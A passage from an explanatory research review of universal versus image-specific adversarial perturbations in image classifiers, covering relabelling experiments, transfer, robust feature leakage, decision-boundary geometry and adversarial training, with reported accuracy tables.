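3. Save the result with the label "bird".
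4. Do the same for the whole training set, then train a new network on it from scratch.
5. Test the new network on clean photographs with their correct labels.

Most of the training set looks mislabelled to a person. The targets are random, so the visible objects don't predict the new labels, and the network can learn only from the perturbations. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the network would score at chance level on clean photographs.

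Ilyas and colleagues also ran a harder version, in which a fixed rule assigns the target, so that every dog might become a "bird". A network that learns from the visible dogs then gets clean dogs wrong. The table gives accuracy on clean test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
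| Perturbed, targets from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Image-specific perturbations therefore contain a lot of information that also helps to classify clean photographs. Other attacks may work differently. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights instead of features of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful more broadly, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

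### Universal perturbations contain less of this signal

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with universal perturbations and random targets. Computing one for every image would take too long, so they used the same perturbation for a whole batch. They kept only the images on which it succeeded, and reduced the image-specific training set accordingly. New ResNet-18 networks then reached these accuracies on clean images, where chance is 10%:

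| Dataset and size limit | Trained on image-specific perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10, ℓ2, ε = 6.0 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 1.0 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

The universal perturbations give only a fifth to a quarter as much accuracy above chance as the image-specific ones. For comparison, a ResNet-18 whose features stay fixed at their random starting values scores more than 30%.

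The new network may learn too narrow a rule. If thousands of "bird" images contain almost the same faint head in the same place, the network can memorise that pattern, which no clean photograph contains. The accuracy would then understate how much the perturbation has in common with real birds. Park and colleagues tried using a larger number of distinct perturbations and varying their appearance in other ways, but accuracy rose only slightly. However, perturbations for the same target tend to look alike, so these controls may not have added much variety. Shifting the perturbation by a random amount on each training image would be a better test.

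Drawing the base set from a single class also made little difference. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 23.9% when all the base images came from one of the ten classes, and to 27.1% when they came from one of the original ImageNet classes, such as a single breed of terrier.

### Transfer to other networks

If two networks learn similar features from the same data, a perturbation that exploits these features in one should also fool the other. Ilyas and colleagues found some support for this when they trained five kinds of network on a relabelled dataset made with a ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from it were also most often fooled by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50.

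Park and colleagues computed perturbations on a ResNet-18 and tested them on a VGG16 and on a second ResNet-18 trained from a different random start. They counted only images on which the perturbation had fooled the first network, and left out images of the target class. Image-specific perturbations transferred better than universal ones to both networks, for all ten target classes. They conclude that networks share fewer of the features that universal perturbations use.

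However, the comparison may exaggerate the difference. At ε = 6.0, an image-specific attack succeeds on every training image, probably by a large margin in many cases, while a universal perturbation may only just succeed. An attack that only just succeeds on one network is less likely to transfer to another, whatever features it uses. Comparing images on which both attacks favor the target class by a similar margin would remove the image-specific attack's advantage.

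Universal perturbations on full ImageNet transfer poorly when the attacker wants a particular label. Zhang and colleagues computed five perturbations, including the VGG19 "sea lion" perturbation described earlier, each on a different network, and tested each one on the other four networks. Apart from transfers between VGG16 and VGG19, no attack success rate exceeded 1.63%, though the perturbations still changed between 34.9% and 60.4% of the labels in those tests. The untargeted perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed in 2016 changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of labels on networks other than the one used to compute them.

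Part of this could be general disruption, since random noise alone changed 42.7% of VGG16's labels in the experiment on dominant labels. A perturbation may therefore change many networks' predictions without containing anything that they all classify as a sea lion.

### More photographs, clearer patterns, less to learn from

Park and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with base sets of different sizes, from K = 1 (an image-specific perturbation) to K = 256:

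| Images in the base set (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network on clean images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

(The last figure is lower than the 23.2% above partly because they used one fixed set of training settings for this series, instead of choosing the best from a grid.)

By contrast, the pictures of "bird" perturbations get clearer as K grows, though they become obviously recognisable only from about K = 64. A person can see a bird in the perturbation from 256 photographs but not in the one from a single photograph, yet a new network learns far more about birds from the single-photograph kind.

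Most of the signal disappears before the bird becomes clear, though. Accuracy falls to 21.8% by K = 32 and drops less than three more points by K = 256. Optimising over many photographs seems to remove most of the features first and produce a clear shape only later, which suggests that the recognisable pattern doesn't push the other features out.

The early loss probably occurs because many cues for "bird" work only when added to certain photographs, so they cancel out in the average gradient over a large base set. An image-specific attack can use any cue that suits its photograph. Across tens of thousands of such images, the new network is trained on a wide range of cues, each too weak or scattered for a person to notice in any one picture. The network can learn from regularities spread over the whole training set, without the single coherent shape that a person needs.

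Park and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that two photographs have to share a limited perturbation budget. If that were the reason, a perturbation for two photographs at ε = 6.0 would be about as informative as one for a single photograph at ε = 3.0. The new network scored 57.1% with the two-photograph perturbation and 76.6% with the single-photograph one, so sharing the budget does not explain the lower score.

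Base sets built from altered copies of a single photograph produced perturbations that looked similar to ordinary universal ones, but were less distinct and transferred less well. Recognisable patterns therefore don't require a variety of photographs, although variety helps.

### Could robust features explain the signal?

A bird's head that people can recognise seems like a robust feature. A small perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly towards the target in every image, though it can't reverse the feature's link to the label. Over a whole training set, these shifts might create enough correlation with the target for a new network to learn from. Park and colleagues call this robust feature leakage, and ran several checks for it.

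The first check uses ℓ∞ perturbations and shifts the labels by a fixed rule like that of Ilyas and colleagues. Each image gets the label after its own, and the last label wraps around to the first. The robust features in a photograph of a dog are now paired with the wrong label, and the slight leakage is far too weak to outweigh them. A network that learned only from robust features should therefore score below 10% on clean images. The new networks scored up to 19.1%, compared with 26.5% with random targets, so some of the signal must come from non-robust features.

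**Fixed features.** In the second check, the researchers took the features that a trained network computes just before its last layer, kept them fixed, and trained only a new last layer on the relabelled ℓ∞ images:

| Source of the fixed features | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 36.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 from a different random start | 35.0% |
| Ordinary VGG16 | 26.4% |
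| Robust model | 22.3% |

The ordinary features do better than the robust ones, so the perturbations contain a signal that robust features do not capture. The second row shows that an independently trained network picks up almost as much of this signal, which is evidence that universal perturbations do not mainly exploit bugs in one set of weights.

But 22.3% is 12.3 points above chance, while a network trained from scratch on the same data is 16.5 points above it. As Park and colleagues say, leakage can't account for everything, but on these figures it could account for a good part of what a new network learns. The comparison is rough, since the robust model learned its features from correctly labelled images.

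The third check tests how networks respond when the perturbation gets stronger. The researchers took a "bird" perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 6.0, computed on an ordinary network, multiplied it by a range of factors, and measured the attack success rate. The rate rose with the strength on that network and on an independently trained ordinary network, but the robust model didn't respond at any strength tested. If the perturbation worked mainly by shifting robust features, amplifying it should eventually have affected the robust model too.

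A control experiment showed that the robust model could respond to a universal perturbation. It used a perturbation computed on the robust model itself, with a norm of 30.0. The robust model responded to scaled versions of this perturbation, which also fooled the ordinary network even when scaled down.

Finally, they repeated the test with separate patches of the original "bird" perturbation, ranging from clearly recognisable to meaningless. None of the patches affected the robust model. On ordinary networks, the patches ranked in the same order at every strength, with the more recognisable ones scoring higher. This supports the patch test, because its ranking could have depended on the particular norm to which the patches were scaled.

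Only the patch version of the scaling test provides evidence about regions. The relabelling, transfer, shifted-label and fixed-feature experiments all use whole perturbations, so the features that a new network learns from might come from the bird's head, the background texture, or both. Repeating the relabelling experiment with only the most recognisable patches, and then with everything except those patches, would help distinguish these possibilities.

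The scaling test covers only one target and a few patches, and success rates can miss small effects. The fixed-feature check suggests that the robust model's features change slightly in response to universal perturbations, though it used ℓ∞ perturbations instead of ℓ2 ones. The "bird" logit could therefore rise in the robust model without becoming the largest. Reporting the logits would show whether "no response" means no change or a change too small to alter the prediction.

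Oddly, the robust model doesn't classify the amplified pattern as a bird, although people recognise one in it and robust models supposedly rely on features closer to the ones people use. However, people see the pattern on a plain background, while the network receives it overlaid on a photograph. Testing the robust model on the amplified pattern alone could show whether this explains the difference.

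### Three explanations and what they predict about location

Park and colleagues suggest that some non-robust features make sense to people, and that networks may rely partly on very faint but intelligible cues, such as a bird's head. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) similarly proposes that many non-robust features respond to small but highly predictive parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. This would explain how a pattern can be recognisable and still leave a robust model unaffected. If so, the effective regions should be the ones that show part of the target class, and they should keep much of their effect when moved.

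Zhang and colleagues instead conclude from their logit correlations that the perturbation's own features overpower those of the photograph. These features need not be recognisable or confined to one place. A region should be effective if it changes the logits a lot and still does so when added to a photograph. The "sea lion" made from white images almost never worked on photographs, which shows why the second condition matters.

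The geometric explanation starts from the decision boundary, the set of images at which the two leading logits are tied. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many photographs. Each such perturbation is perpendicular to the nearest part of the boundary. If the boundary's orientation near each photograph were unrelated to its orientation near the others, a universal perturbation would have to be about as strong as random noise. They estimated that random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to fool the classifier, for pixel values from 0 to 255, while their universal perturbations needed only 2,000.

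To see how much these directions have in common, they scaled the smallest perturbations to equal length, collected them in a matrix and computed its singular values. These values show how many independent directions are needed to describe most of the collection. The values fell quickly, so relatively few directions were enough. They then drew a random vector from the space spanned by the 100 most important directions. At a norm of 2,000, this vector changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. An optimised universal perturbation of the same norm reached 85%.

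Shared directions explain part of the vulnerability, and choosing the best of them explains much of the rest. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) adds that universal perturbations must exist when the decision boundary curves towards many of the images along common directions, which shortens their distance to it.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connect these directions to particular classes. For each class, they averaged the curvature of the boundary over many images and took the most strongly curved directions. Moving an image along one of them, forwards or backwards, often raised that class's score until the classifier predicted it, largely regardless of what the image showed. For example, adding a mild diamond stripe made the classifier label a deer as a frog. The score curves for different images had almost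 the same shape and mostly differed in height, which suggests that the pattern's contribution simply adds to that of the rest of the image.

When images were reduced to their components along the most curved directions, a small number of these directions was often enough for the network to classify the images about as well as before. The energy of attacks was also concentrated in these directions. The network therefore seems to be most vulnerable along the same directions it uses for ordinary classification.

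Blocking these directions should therefore reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank images for AlexNet from 227 pixels across to 100 and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy on 2,000 images fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. Existing image-specific attacks then fooled the network on 41.65% of the images instead of all of them, but making the attacks ten times stronger raised this to 88.30%.

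The pictures of these directions show stripes and other simple structures with no clear link to the class, so a recognisable shape is evidently not necessary for moving many images to a chosen label. However, Park and colleagues used different networks and datasets, and a different procedure that directly optimised for success on many photographs under a norm limit.

The geometric explanation makes no prediction about location until someone measures where in the image the shared directions have their energy. That would be easy to do. For a targeted attack, we could compute the smallest perturbation that moves each photograph to "bird", find the directions that these perturbations share, and work out how much of each patch's energy lies along them. The three explanations then lead to different tests:

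| Explanation | Regions that should score highest | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Faint but recognisable cues | Those that show part of the target class | Unrecognisable patches of equal norm score just as high |
| Features that overpower the image | Those that move the logits most, even over a photograph | Patches succeed although the photograph still determines most of the logits |
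| Shared boundary geometry | Those with the most energy along the shared directions | Patches with little energy along them score just as high |

The published patch scores favour recognisable cues, subject to the reservations about who judged the pictures. They don't rule out the other two explanations, because nobody seems to have measured the logit response or the shared directions patch by patch. All three explanations can also be true at once. One of the shared directions could look like a faint bird's head, and the head could outweigh the photograph's own content because the network is so sensitive to that direction.

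### How adversarial training changes the perturbations

Adversarial training perturbs the training images while the network learns, so that non-robust features, which an attacker can reverse, become less useful to the network. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) measured this effect on small images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Networks mostly learned non-robust features under ordinary training, while adversarial training suppressed those features and strengthened the robust ones.

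Adversarial training weakens universal perturbations, as expected if they depend on non-robust features. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) found it "surprisingly effective", even though it isn't designed for universal perturbations. The paper also describes a compromise, shared adversarial training, which computes perturbations for groups of images and loses less accuracy on clean images. Park and colleagues report that universal perturbations against adversarially trained networks are much easier to see. Their perturbation for the robust model had five times the usual norm, and so 25 times the energy.

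Training on a fixed set of universal perturbations works less well. In the 2016 study, the fooling rate was still 76.2% after the first round of retraining. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then computed ten new perturbations against the retrained network and trained on those, but the fooling rate rose to 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%.

Updating the perturbations during training seems to solve much of this problem, at least on small images. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) keeps one universal perturbation per class and updates it along with the network's weights. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network correctly classified 94.9% of clean images and 94.8% of images with a universal perturbation of ℓ∞ norm at most 8/255.

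The high clean accuracy suggests that resisting universal perturbations reduces accuracy far less than resisting image-specific ones. When Park and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against image-specific ℓ2 perturbations, its clean accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 94.8% for their ordinary network. This difference fits the relabelling results, because a network that loses only the features used by universal perturbations would lose little useful information. It fits less well with Jetley and colleagues' claim that robustness must reduce accuracy, though that claim concerns attacks in general. The two CIFAR-10 studies used different networks and limits on perturbation size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

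Perturbations computed on robust models may also fool a wider range of networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers and found that adversarial examples from adversarially trained models transferred significantly better than those from ordinary ones. This finding is about adversarial examples in general, not universal perturbations, but it is consistent with the scaling test, in which the universal perturbation from the robust model fooled an ordinary network while the reverse attack failed.

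It is unclear whether adversarial training also changes which regions are effective. Image-specific perturbations against robust models have more of their components on the pictured object, but a universal perturbation is the same for every photograph, so it can't be matched to the object's position in each one. Running the patch test on the norm-30 perturbation with the robust model as the classifier would test this directly. If the robust model relies on larger and more complete shapes, 80-pixel patches might score poorly alone even where the whole perturbation succeeds.
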